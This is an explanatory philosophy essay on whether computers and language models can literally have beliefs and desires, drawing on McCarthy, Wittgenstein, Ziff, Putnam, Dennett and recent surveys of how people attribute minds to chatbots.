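# Whether computers can really have beliefs and desires

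## What does it mean to say that a machine believes or wants something?

People often describe computers as they describe one another, saying that a phone thinks its owner is still in Lisbon or that a chess program wants to protect its queen. Philosophers call these statements mental-state ascriptions because they say that something believes, wants, knows, intends or feels. Both philosophers and computer scientists study whether such ascriptions can be literally true of an artificial system, and what would make them true. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, asked when someone might legitimately say of a machine that it "knows I want a reservation to Boston", and that it can provide one but won't.

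Each verb in the complaint is true of the program under different conditions. For "knows", the program must at least hold a correct record of what the traveller wants, which means representing a person's state of mind as well as flights and fares. "Can" is easier to satisfy, because it requires only a free seat and the commands to issue the ticket. "Won't" is harder, because failing to issue the ticket isn't enough. A program with a bug or a lost database connection also fails to issue it, but nobody would say that it won't, except in irritation. The word implies that the program has the means and also some goal or policy that counts against using them, such as a rule that holds the last seats for full-fare passengers. The argument is about whether such a rule could ever amount to a preference or an intention.

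### Belief, desire and action

Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than everyday usage suggests. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) define it as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Believing something in this sense doesn't require reflection or imply doubt. For example, most people at a desk believe that there is a desk in front of them.

Belief and desire are both propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and its German translation express the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form of a report of such an attitude as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition. If one farmer hopes that it will rain and her neighbour fears that it will, they have different attitudes to the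 same proposition. All these states have intentionality, which means that they are about something. A belief about Boston has intentionality because it is about Boston, whether or not anyone formed it on purpose.

Saying that a machine believes or wants something means specifying both a proposition and the machine's attitude toward it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that finding the concepts *kill* and *humans* active inside an AI system does not show whether the system represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even someone who knew the whole proposition, such as that a war has broken out, would still need to know whether the system believes it or has it as a goal.

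Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by direction of fit. A belief should match the world, while a desire moves someone to change the world to match it. In 1957, Elizabeth Anscombe gave the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the purchases differ from the list, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, but if they differ from the detective's notes, the mistake is in the notes. In a booking program, the count of seats sold works like the detective's notes and a sales target works like the shopping list. The same entry, "180 seats sold", could be either. It is a count if the program corrects it when sales fall short, and a target if the program cuts fares instead.

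Philosophers have found it hard to turn this picture, known as direction of fit, into a definition of belief and desire. Michael Smith proposed in 1994 that a belief that p tends to disappear when its holder has a perception with the content that not-p, whereas a desire that p tends to last and to dispose its holder to bring p about. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reply with counterexamples. An experienced driver sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road and still believes that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan stops wanting her team to win as soon as it starts to lose. Smith's definition could handle the driver's case by counting only perceptions that she accepts as evidence, but accepting something as evidence already involves belief, so the definition would be circular. Sobel and Copp conclude that direction of fit cannot explain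 what beliefs and desires are. It can still serve as a rough guide to which of a machine's internal states might be beliefs and which might be desires.

Neither belief nor desire produces action alone. According to the most widely held theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about, so the definition of desire already includes belief. Belief also depends on desire. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also thinks umbrellas keep off water and wants to stay dry. Robert Stalnaker, quoted in Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), therefore defined the two together. On his definition, to believe that P is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if P, along with one's other beliefs, were true.

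Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. Because behaviour depends on these states in combination, a single action can fit more than one explanation. Suppose a flight-booking program refuses to sell a ticket. It may aim to serve every customer but have the flight recorded as full, or it may have seats recorded as available but aim to keep them back. Only more of its behaviour or a look at its records would show which explanation is right.

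### Believing under a description

Reports of attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, break a usual rule of logic, and this provides a test for them. Normally, swapping two names for the same thing doesn't make a true sentence false. If Superman is strong, then Clark Kent is strong, because they are the same man. The swap fails in a report of what Lois Lane believes, because she believes that Superman is strong but does not believe that Clark Kent is. The logician Gottlob Frege raised this puzzle in 1892. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* explains his answer that a name after "believes that" stands for the believer's way of thinking of the man, not the man himself.

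McCarthy (1979), in *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions*, needed the distinction for a practical reason. Suppose that Mike and Mary have the same telephone number. If Pat dialled Mike's number, Pat dialled Mary's. If Pat knows Mike's number, it does not follow that Pat knows Mary's, and a program that has to work out whom to ask for a number will go wrong if its logic permits that inference. McCarthy's remedy was to give the program separate terms for things and for concepts of things. In his notation, *telephone mike* is the number and *Telephone Mike* is the concept of Mike's number, and a function called *denot* leads from a concept to whatever it picks out. So

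denot(Telephone Mike) = denot(Telephone Mary)

can hold while *Telephone Mike* and *Telephone Mary* remain two different concepts. Dialling relates Pat to the number. Knowing relates Pat to a concept, and a fact about Pat and one concept does not carry over to the other.

One test for whether a machine has beliefs is whether its behaviour depends on how it represents a thing, and not just on which thing it is. Many simple programs pass. For example, an airline's database may list the same traveller under her name and under an account number, with nothing linking the entries. The program may then grant her a discount when she is looked up by account number and refuse it when she is looked up by name. This is a good reason to describe the program in terms of what it has on record, but a weak reason to credit it with beliefs, since a careless clerk using a card index would produce the same result.

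### Representing, believing and feeling

In the comic dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a speaker mentions a model's beliefs. Under questioning, the speaker retreats to "belief-like representation" and then to "risk representations", and the audience protests that models don't feel things. The joke depends on treating three questions as one: whether a system represents anything, whether it has beliefs and desires, and whether it feels anything.

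Representation is the least demanding requirement for belief. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and so guide them down, away from surface water, whose oxygen is toxic to them. On Fred Dretske's theory, a state represents something when it has the function of indicating it, so the magnets count as representations. Dretske still denied that the bacteria have beliefs, because he thought belief requires a network of such states, partly produced by learning and ready to guide behaviour. He thought that how rich the network must be depends on where we draw the boundary of the word "belief".

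Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may represent facts without believing them. *Are language models rational?* (2024) rejects as too simple the argument that these models have beliefs because they can name the capital of France, and so know what it is, and knowledge is true, well-supported belief. A model's internal states could represent Paris as the capital without being beliefs, because truth is the standard of correctness for belief, and a false belief is defective simply because it is false. Goldstein and Levinstein also separate representation from belief. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire also require.

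Another question is whether believing or wanting something requires phenomenal consciousness, which is felt experience. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, so a belief need not be accompanied by experience at every moment. Whether something that never had any experience could believe anything is harder to say. Desire is harder still, because it ordinarily has several parts. Someone who wants tea tends to go and make it, finds the thought of it pleasant, and keeps returning to the idea. On the action-based theory, only the tendency to act is essential, and a machine without feelings could have it. Galen Strawson considers pleasure and displeasure central to desire, and holds that nothing without consciousness has beliefs or desires at all. If he is right, showing that a machine has no feelings would also show that it wants nothing, but that conclusion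 needs an argument and does not follow from the meaning of the words.

### Four ways to take the sentence

Someone who says that the program won't give her a seat may mean it literally. The verb then refers to the same kind of state or act as it does in a person, and the sentence is true only if the program has that state or performs that act. Carrie Figdor defends this reading for biologists who write that neurons predict and plants choose. According to a review of her book *Pieces of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she argues only that the claim about neurons is about predicting, not that neurons do predict. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, take the same view of researchers who report how confident a language model is. These researchers run experiments to measure the confidence, and they worry that a model might merely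 imitate a person with well-judged confidence, which would be an odd worry if they thought there was nothing to measure. Keeling and Street nonetheless find the evidence that models have such states inconclusive.

Or she may be speaking metaphorically. The program's behaviour resembles a refusal, and if pressed she would describe it in terms of rules and seat counts. English grammar makes it easy to move from this reading to the literal one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a verb like "say" can by itself lead readers to take its subject for an intentional speaker.

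People can do more with a useful fiction than with a metaphor, because they can reason within it. For example, a travel agent who imagines that a booking program wants to keep its last seats can work out what will happen if she asks again for a more expensive ticket. Fictionalists think that ascribing beliefs, even to human beings, resembles this kind of storytelling, and that it can be useful even if the beliefs do not exist.

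The remaining option is to give words like "believe" a new sense. Chalmers proposes "generalized" propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. A thermostat that represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims at 70 has them. In the abstract of a later talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes language models as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The new vocabulary lets researchers explain what a system does, but it does not answer whether the system has beliefs in the original sense. Figdor objects to coining separate terms for separate species because she thinks it hides real continuities.

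### Four theories of what a belief is

Whether a machine could literally have beliefs depends on what beliefs are. Representationalists hold that a belief is an inner state that represents the world and plays the right part in reasoning and action. On this view, judging whether a machine has beliefs depends on what researchers find inside it. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find it hard to deny that agents that run on language models have beliefs and desires as the representationalist Jerry Fodor understood them.

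Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, regardless of what material fills that role, much as a hard drive is a hard drive whether it is made of plastic or steel. This suggests that machines could in principle have beliefs and desires, but the answer depends largely on how the functionalist defines the role. A machine can fill a role based on behaviour or on folk psychology, our everyday understanding of the mind, but a role based on the detailed workings of human psychology may exclude anything built differently. Functionalism is also compatible with representationalism, and Fodor held both.

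Interpretivists say that having beliefs and desires means being well interpreted as having them, and of the four groups they are the most willing to attribute them to machines. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and he accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs. Eliminativists reply that beliefs and desires, as folk psychology conceives them, do not exist, any more than the celestial spheres of old astronomy do. On their view, the sentence about the booking program is false, including the part that says what the traveller wants.

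### Language models and language agents

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the question "Who directed Fight Club?", an example from Keeling and Street, the network converts each token into a long list of numbers, adjusts the lists over many layers based on the surrounding text, and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. During training, developers run the network on vast amounts of existing text, compare its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjust its billions of internal settings to reduce the error. To produce text, a program picks one token at random according to the network's probabilities, perhaps "David", adds it to the question, and runs the network again, perhaps to get "Fincher". Further training, often with ratings from people or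 other AI systems, turns this predictor into a usable assistant. Developers build a language agent by connecting such a model to memory and to tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and running it in a loop. The model writes a step, software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next step. Coding agents split a task into parts, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails.

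Whether a verb like "believes" fits depends partly on which of these things the speaker means. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, observes that the bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, and he finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something so passive. In his view, the word "belief" needs fewer caveats as builders add conversation, vision, tools and finally a body. If an airline put a language agent in charge of its bookings, a traveller could make McCarthy's complaint about it word for word. "Knows", if it applied to anything, would apply to what the model does with her typed request. "Can" would depend on the booking tool, and "won't" might depend on a line of English in the airline's instructions.

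## Are mental words reserved for human beings and creatures like them?

A traveller who says that a booking program knows what she wants could be mistaken in two ways. The program might not know, as a new clerk might not. Or the word "knows" might not properly apply to programs at all, in which case her sentence is neither true nor false. Several philosophers have taken the second view of machines in general. They argue that the rules for using words such as "thinks" and "feels" determine what kind of thing those words can describe. On this view, a person who says "the machine thinks" has misused a word, and no discovery about the machine could prove her right.

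The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave an early version in 1949, when computers ran on glass valves like those in radio sets. If people start saying that wireless valves think, he said, "we may despair of language". Wolfe Mays, in *Can Machines Think?* (1952), explained the remark by what people usually mean by "machine", which is something that has no private life and doesn't daydream over its work. On that meaning, "thinking machine" comes close to a contradiction. This version is easy to avoid, because someone who built a thing that seemed to daydream could agree with Mays and stop calling it a machine. An argument about the word "think" would be harder to avoid, because it would apply to the thing under any name.

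### Wittgenstein and the wriggling fly

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that one can say that something sees, is blind, has sensations or is conscious only if it is a living human being or "resembles (behaves like) a living human being" (section 281). He wrote in section 360 that "a machine cannot think" is not an empirical statement, because people say that something thinks only if it is a human being or like one. In the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in the 1930s, he had compared the sentence "a machine thinks" to asking whether the number 3 has a colour.

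The comparison depends on his view of how such words get their meaning. Children learn "pain" in situations where people cry, limp and comfort one another, and the word has no use apart from behaviour of that kind. In section 284, he says that we cannot see how to begin ascribing a sensation to a stone, but when we look at a wriggling fly, pain "seems able to get a foothold". The fly may not be in pain, but its wriggling is the sort of thing that could count as a reason for saying it is.

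The answer therefore depends largely on what "resembles" covers. Douglas Long sets out rival readings in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010). Oswald Hanfling thought that a science-fiction android would qualify, since it would join in ordinary talk about thoughts and sensations and would protest if people doubted that it felt pain. Anita Avramides thought that a clever robot might fool people at first but would eventually do something that changed their attitude. Long objects that this is only a prediction about robots and doesn't apply to Hanfling's android, which by definition behaves just like a person. His own reading emphasizes "living". He imagines a mechanical beetle with a watch battery that crawls over a table as realistically as any insect. Once people know what it is, he thinks, its movements no longer give them even a slight basis for applying the idea of pain to it.

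Wittgenstein's text does not clearly support Long's view. In section 360 he adds that people also say that dolls, and no doubt ghosts, think, and neither is a living organism. He regarded talk about a doll's pain as secondary, because only people who already talk about human pain could understand it. But talk about a machine's thoughts might be secondary in the same way and still have a good use.

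Chatbots make the question harder because they resemble people mainly in their use of words. *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User With Calvino's Literature Machine* (2024) treats extending everyday psychological language to chatbots as a temptation made possible by their literary fluency. It is hard to say whether something that converses, but never winces or reaches for a glass, behaves like a living human being, and Section 281 gives no method for weighing the resemblances.

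### Ziff's rule about living things

Paul Ziff removed the vagueness by making life a requirement. In "The Feelings of Robots" (*Analysis*, 1959), he argued that only living creatures can literally have feelings, and that robots cannot because they are mechanisms and not living creatures. His evidence was what English speakers can and cannot say. There could be "a broken-down robot but not a dead one", as Long (1994) quotes him in *Why Machines Can Neither Think nor Feel*. Ziff extended the point to other verbs, arguing that robots may calculate but will not literally reason, and may take things but will not literally borrow them. Okamoto (2018) notes in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate* that none of this depends on the state of technology. If Ziff was right, improving robots would bring them no closer to having feelings.

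He also argued that engineers could program a robot to act exhausted after lifting a feather, or to cry out when someone caresses it. Such behaviour would depend on the maker's whim and would reveal nothing about the robot's feelings. Long adds that a robot that slumps after lifting a heavy load reveals no more, since its maker has only chosen a more convincing cue.

*Analysis* soon printed two replies, J.J.C. Smart's "Professor Ziff on Robots" and Ninian Smart's "Robots Incorporated". Ziff's own list of verbs raises a difficulty for him. At one time only people calculated. In 1950 Alan Turing could still write of a "human computer", meaning someone working out sums on paper, because "computer" had until recently been a job title. Nine years later Ziff allowed that robots may calculate. If "calculate" could come to apply to machines without being misused, he needed to explain why "reason"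 could not.

Long's explanation is that people understand what an animal is doing because they know it needs food, looks for mates and avoids injury. A robot on an assembly line may "try" again and again to weld a joint that is out of position, but any frustrated intentions belong to the people who run the line. Long draws on Jay Rosenberg's diagnosis of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking key words out of a user's statements and building questions from them. Rosenberg agreed that ELIZA didn't understand its clients, but thought the real trouble was that it didn't care.

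This is a better argument than Ziff's, but it is no longer about the rules of English. It rests on two claims, that mental states require needs and that machines have no needs of their own, and either could be wrong. Rosenberg himself thought it logically possible that a machine would one day have purposes. He thought restricting personhood to animals would be a prejudice, "protoplasmic chauvinism".

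### Putnam's robot

Ziff gave Hilary Putnam another argument in conversation. Suppose something grows in the garden like a flower, but a gardener takes it apart and finds gears and vacuum tubes. She would call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. Ziff inferred that structure, not behaviour, determines whether a thing is alive, and he assumed that only living things can be conscious. Putnam replied in *Robots: Machines or Artificially Created Life?* (1964) that structure matters so much with plants because they hardly behave. When something acts like an animal or a person, he argued, the organisation of its behaviour counts too, and the two criteria, structure and behaviour, can conflict.

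He also thought that Ziff's conclusion was too strong. If "conscious robot" were a contradiction like "married bachelor", people could not imagine a robot in love, but they plainly can. In L. Frank Baum's children's novel *Ozma of Oz* (1907), a clockwork man is described on his label as able to think, speak, act and do everything except live. Children easily follow the story, even though the idea may be absurd.

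Putnam's own argument concerns a robot called Oscar, who is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being. Oscar obeys the same psychological laws as people do, which is a stronger condition than behaving similarly. The simplest account of what he would do in any circumstances therefore mentions the same states, such as preferences, beliefs and sensations, related to one another in the same ways. He differs only in what he is made of. When a switch called flip-flop 72 is on, Oscar is in the state that plays the role that seeing red plays in people. Putnam asks whether Oscar really sees red and whether he is conscious. Putnam uses "conscious" to mean having feelings, thoughts and attitudes, so his answer covers belief as well as sensation.

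He rejects all the arguments he considers on both sides. Some people say that a robot only plays back its programmer's wit, as a record plays back music. But Oscar can learn, and may invent jokes that no programmer thought of. Others say that Oscar is an artefact whose designer chose his behaviour in advance. But if human beings discovered that they were artefacts too, they would hardly conclude that they had never been conscious. On the other side, some materialists say that the sensation of red is a brain process. Even if they are right, they have not said whether "sensation of red" covers only the human process or Oscar's different one as well.

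That leaves the view that Oscar either is or is not conscious and that nobody can ever know which. Putnam argues against this view by imagining that the robots build their own machines, which he calls ROBOTS. A robot philosopher knows everything about how the ROBOTS work, physically and psychologically, and wonders whether they have sensations. A human onlooker would see no reason to think a further fact was hidden from this philosopher. The question seems to have an answer because it is grammatical and the philosopher can imagine being a ROBOT.

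Putnam suggests that people stand in the same relation to robots as the robots do to ROBOTS. He concludes that whether robots are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". People have to decide whether to treat robots as fellow members of their linguistic community. If they do, they can find out whether a particular robot is conscious the same way they find out about one another. Until they decide, the statement that Oscar is conscious is neither true nor false.

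If a decision has to be made, Putnam would rather extend mental words to robots. He finds discrimination based on the softness or hardness of a body as silly as discrimination based on skin colour. The comparison is a good reply to Ziff, since two beings with the same psychology might differ only in their materials. It is a weaker reason for extending words about feeling, because racial discrimination wrongs people who suffer from it, and Putnam leaves undecided whether a robot can suffer. Rogers Albritton, who commented on the paper, thought Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote". He granted that people faced with an endlessly talking robot might "helplessly" accept it as one of them, but he was unsure what their acceptance would amount to.

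Oscar is also a very special case. Unlike Oscar, a booking program does not obey the psychological laws that people obey. Putnam did not think that having some kind of psychology was enough. He allowed that the mechanical mice the engineer Claude Shannon had built as a model of conditioning had a psychology, but added that nobody would call them alive or conscious. People might reasonably apply one mental word but not another to a machine that is like a person only in some ways.

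### Brains that guess and decide

Scientists had meanwhile been applying mental words to parts of people. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker complained that neuroscientists routinely describe the brain as believing, guessing and deciding. Francis Crick, for example, had written that people see what their brains believe is there. Bennett and Hacker called this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. The fallacy is to ascribe to a part of a creature what it only makes sense to ascribe to the whole.

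A woman may believe that it is raining, but on their view her brain neither believes this nor fails to, just as an aeroplane flies but its engine does not. They relied on Wittgenstein's section 281. A brain does nothing, such as reaching for an umbrella, that would show what it believed.

In machines, the charge applies primarily to components. A travel agent might say that the seat-counting routine wants to hold some seats back, when at most the whole program wants to. A complete robot is not part of a larger creature, so Bennett and Hacker would have to exclude it because it doesn't resemble a living human being. This raises the disagreement between Hanfling and Long again.

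Daniel Dennett answered Bennett and Hacker in "Philosophy as Naive Anthropology" (2007). He agreed that explanations of people differ from explanations of their parts, a distinction he had drawn himself in 1969. But he denied that they had found a rule that the scientists were breaking. He argued that what speakers will accept is a matter of fact that has to be established by the kind of research anthropologists do, because a philosopher who consults only his own sense of what sounds wrong learns mostly about his own use of words.

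Dennett also thought that the scientists extended these words in an orderly, useful way. They explain how a person recognises a face, for example, by dividing the job among parts that each do something simpler, and they keep dividing until a simple mechanism could do each job. Parts in the middle of this hierarchy do something similar enough to guessing or deciding to justify using those words in a weakened sense.

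Bennett and Hacker allowed scientists to give old words new senses, provided they explain the new sense and stop drawing conclusions that follow only from the old one. This demand is fair, and people can often meet it. If a booking program "knows" that a flight is full, a travel agent can expect it to refuse a sale and offer another flight, as a clerk would, but not to feel foolish if it is wrong. The more of the usual conclusions hold, the less the new use looks like a mistake. Dennett's demand for evidence about how people use mental words is also fair, and psychologists have since gathered a good deal of evidence about how people apply them to machines.

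### What people say about machines

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. But he did not believe that usage could settle whether machines think. Earlier in the paper, he considered defining "machine" and "think" by how people commonly use them, and called this absurd because it would make the question one for a Gallup poll. He proposed instead to test whether a machine could pass for a person in typed conversation.

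The prediction has partly come true, decades late. Companies sell chatbots with a "thinking" mode, and *Deanthropomorphising NLP* found that researchers often describe models in human terms in English-language publications. Journalists do so even more openly. But the paper also urges researchers to choose more appropriate language, so anyone who speaks of machines thinking can still expect to be contradicted sometimes.

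In an early survey of public views on chatbots, published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. About two-thirds gave it more than the lowest possible rating. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people who used ChatGPT more often also rated it higher.

Julian Koplin and Megan Frances Moss give a lower figure in an article that ScienceAlert republished. They write that roughly one in three chatbot users has thought their chatbot might be conscious, but they don't describe the sample or the wording of the question. The two figures are compatible, because choosing a point slightly above the bottom of a scale takes less conviction than suspecting one's own chatbot of being conscious.

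*Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a more detailed experiment from Princeton and Stanford. It analyses answers from 470 American adults with little or no knowledge of AI. One group watched a video of less than five minutes that explained how language models predict the next word. A second watched a video about using them as tools, and a third watched one that said talking to a language model is like talking to a close friend. A fourth group saw no video. Everyone then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable").

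The researchers sorted the 40 items into three groups, mostly following an earlier study of how people think about minds. "Mind" covers perceiving and thinking, "heart" covers emotions and moral life, and "body" covers bodily sensations and acting on one's own initiative. The average ratings were as follows.

| Items | No video | Machine video | Tool video | Companion video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
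| Mind | 4.58 | 4.54 | 4.55 | 5.05 |
| Heart | 2.48 | 2.40 | 2.58 | 3.05 |
| Body | 1.63 | 1.46 | 1.57 | 2.00 |

The companion video raised the ratings in all three groups by about half a point or a little less. Learning how the models work made no reliable difference. The companion video also raised ratings for the 35 capacities the narrator did not mention, which averaged 3.05 among people who watched it and 2.66 among people who saw no video.

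### Knowing, wanting and feeling

People evidently attribute knowledge to language models far more readily than hunger or joy. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, likewise distinguish between attributing intelligence to these systems, such as reasoning and planning, and attributing experience, such as emotions. Arthur C. Clarke made a similar distinction in his novel *2001*. As Long points out, Clarke wrote that the ship's computer Hal could think by "any sensible definition of the word", but treated emotion as something only living things have.

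Belief and desire do not fall neatly on the side of intelligence, however. Among people who saw no video in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, "knowing things" came third of the 13 mind items, while "holding beliefs" was a heart item and came seventh of 12. Philosophers usually suppose that anyone who knows something also believes it, so it is odd that people grant knowledge so much more freely. They may have taken "holding beliefs" to mean having convictions, such as religious or political ones, rather than simply taking something to be true, as philosophers use the term. Or they may have meant little more by "knowing" than storing correct information, which an encyclopedia also does.

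The items about wanting were split in a similar way. "Working toward a goal" ranked sixth among the mind items, while "having desires" ranked eighth of the 15 body items, just below "experiencing joy". People seem willing to say that a language model pursues something but reluctant to say that it wants it, perhaps because "desire" suggests longing or pleasure. The group names are only a rough guide, since "doing computations" counted as a heart item. Even so, ordinary speakers who talk freely about what machines are trying to do may not accept that machines have desires.

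### What usage shows about meaning

These results count against the strongest form of the argument from meaning. Participants who had seen no video gave "knowing things" one of their highest ratings. If "a language model knows things" were like "the number 3 is green", most people should refuse to call it even partly true.

The low ratings for feelings support Ziff less than they seem to, because participants rated every item on the same scale. Someone who found "a language model gets hungry" meaningless and someone who found it plainly false would both have chosen 1. A questionnaire that offered "false" and "makes no sense" as separate answers would test Ziff's claim more directly.

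A high rating is ambiguous too, because people often ascribe mental states without meaning it literally. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) gives the example of an engineer who is convinced that robots have no minds. He may still say that a robot believes one thing rather than another, because something about its circuits makes that description more fitting. This seems to be common. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review that found users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge have none, especially when the systems use language and respond to what the users do.

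It is also hard to tell whether words have changed their meaning or people have changed their views of machines. The companion video is unlikely to have given "intentions" a new meaning in five minutes. It more probably changed what people thought language models were like, or made them more generous in their answers. The same problem affects comparisons over longer periods. Chen and colleagues observe that people now ascribe more to language models than participants in a 2017 study ascribed to computers and robots. Machines improved greatly in between, so people may be applying the same concepts to more capable machines.

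Agreement among speakers does not make an ascription of mental states true. *AI models as consciousness attributors* distinguishes whether a system is conscious from whether people say it is, and describes a survey of what leads them to say so. Emotional expression and reflection on its own thinking did more than apparent knowledge to make a chatbot seem conscious, though the same cue persuaded some people and put others off. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, even a phrase such as "I might be wrong" can strengthen the impression. A developer could have a chatbot use that phrase by adding one line to its instructions, and more people might then call it conscious, although the underlying model would be unchanged.

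## When is it legitimate to say that a thermostat believes something?

If agreement among speakers does not make an ascription true, anyone who says that a machine believes something needs another standard. McCarthy proposed one in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, partly for practical reasons. A program that plans trips has to work out what travel agents and reservation computers know, so its programmer needs rules that a computer could follow for ascribing knowledge.

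In McCarthy's sense, it is legitimate to ascribe a belief or other mental quality to a machine if doing so gives "the same information" about the machine as it would give about a person. It is useful if it helps people understand how the machine works, predict what it will do, or repair it. McCarthy thought it legitimate to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, though he admitted that nobody needs to say so to understand thermostats. He expected mental words to be most useful for things whose workings people only partly understand.

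### Beliefs in a program that anyone can read

McCarthy noted that anyone with a program's complete listing could in principle find out what it will do by simulating it and its surroundings step by step, without mentioning beliefs. He gave several reasons for ascribing beliefs to the program anyway.

A program's listing doesn't show what state the program is in at a given moment. McCarthy's example was a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. When a user complains that the system won't run his job, a technician may suspect that it believes he has used up his quota or has just had his turn. She can test both guesses while knowing surprisingly little about the code. If she finds a false belief, she needs to look up only how the system stored it and what caused it. Simulating the program instead might be a billion times too slow, and she might not have the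 facts about its surroundings that the simulation requires. No finite number of simulations would establish a general statement, such as that the system turns away every user whose quota it believes is exhausted.

McCarthy acknowledged that these reasons all come from the limits of what people can find out and calculate. He compared mental descriptions to the other levels at which engineers describe computers. A programmer can ignore the transistors because the program's instructions fully determine its result. Mental descriptions of people are never so complete, and predictions based on them can fail even where the underlying physics is deterministic.

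So far this is only a case for the usefulness of such statements. A statement can be useful without being true, as when a teacher explains electric current as water flowing through a pipe. To show that it could be legitimate to ascribe beliefs and intentions to machines, McCarthy also needed to explain what "believes" and "intends" mean in those cases. He thought philosophers had struggled with such words because their methods of definition were too weak, and he proposed two new methods.

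### Definition within an approximate theory

Some concepts have a definite meaning only within a theory that leaves out most of the world. McCarthy's example is a ski instructor who says that a student wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees. A second instructor replies that the student fell because he didn't put his weight on his downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first instructor was right. They can agree because they share a theory of skiing in which a skier can change how far he bends his knees without changing where he puts his weight, and vice versa. Neither has tried to imagine a complete alternative world in which the student bends his knees and everything else stays as similar as possible.

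McCarthy illustrated the same point with numbers. Suppose a theory says that *u* = *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), with *f*(1, 1, 1) = 3 and *f*(2, 1, 1) = 5. If *x*, *y* and *z* are all now 1, then "if *x* were 2, *u* would be 5" is true in the theory, because the theory keeps *y* and *z* fixed. In the world, changing *x* might also change *y*, just as bending the knees might shift a skier's weight. Then no single state of the world corresponds to "*x* is 2 and the rest is as before".

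He used this method to define deliberate action. A machine's output is deliberate if different intentions would have changed it. For example, the booking program refuses to sell its last seats cheaply. In a theory that treats its goals and its records as separate quantities, we can ask what it would have done with the same records but without the goal of keeping seats for full-fare passengers. If it would have sold the ticket, the refusal was deliberate. A failure caused by a lost connection is not deliberate, because it would have happened whatever the program's goals were.

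McCarthy warned that a concept like deliberate action may seem to disappear when someone tries to define it in terms of the complete state of the world. So a programmer who reads the code line by line and finds no intention has not shown that there is none. But a definite answer within a theory is only as credible as the theory, and even astrology gives definite answers about people's characters. McCarthy accepted that whether to adopt a theory is a separate question, which depends on how well the theory fits a wide range of evidence.

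### Judging a whole set of beliefs

His other method, second-order structural definition, is for deciding which beliefs a machine has. If the machine's structure is known, someone can write a predicate B(*s*, *p*), meaning that the machine believes the sentence *p* when it is in state *s*. This amounts to a table of the sentences the machine believes in each state. The observer chooses a convenient language for the sentences, and the machine need not contain them in any form. This let McCarthy discuss the beliefs of dogs and corporations in the same terms.

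Anyone can write such a table for any machine, but most would be absurd. McCarthy thought it impossible to write one general formula that would produce the right table for every machine in every world. He instead proposed a second-order predicate (a predicate that applies to other predicates), β(*W*, *M*, B), which means that B is a good account of belief for machine *M* in world *W*. An account is good if it gives the machine the beliefs one would expect it to have, whether or not they are true.

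McCarthy compared this to solving a cryptogram. A codebreaker can't check the meaning of a single letter, so she guesses a whole cipher and accepts it if it turns the message into plausible text. In the same way, an observer judges a whole system of beliefs by how well it fits the machine. McCarthy thought definitions based on behaviour alone would miss this, because one mental state can keep another from showing. For example, a man may think his friend is thick-headed but be too polite to say so.

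McCarthy listed seven things to look for in B, and applied B to a simple thermostat. If the owner sets it to 22°C, it turns the heat on when the room falls to 21°C, turns it off when the room reaches 23°C, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy's B gives the thermostat three possible beliefs, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK.

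| What McCarthy looks for in B | The thermostat |
|---|---|
| The beliefs include obvious consequences of one another | It does no reasoning |
| Beliefs change in reasonable ways, for example through inference or observation, and not too quickly | Its belief changes when the temperature it measures crosses a limit |
| The beliefs are as consistent as possible | It never believes "too hot" and "too cold" together |
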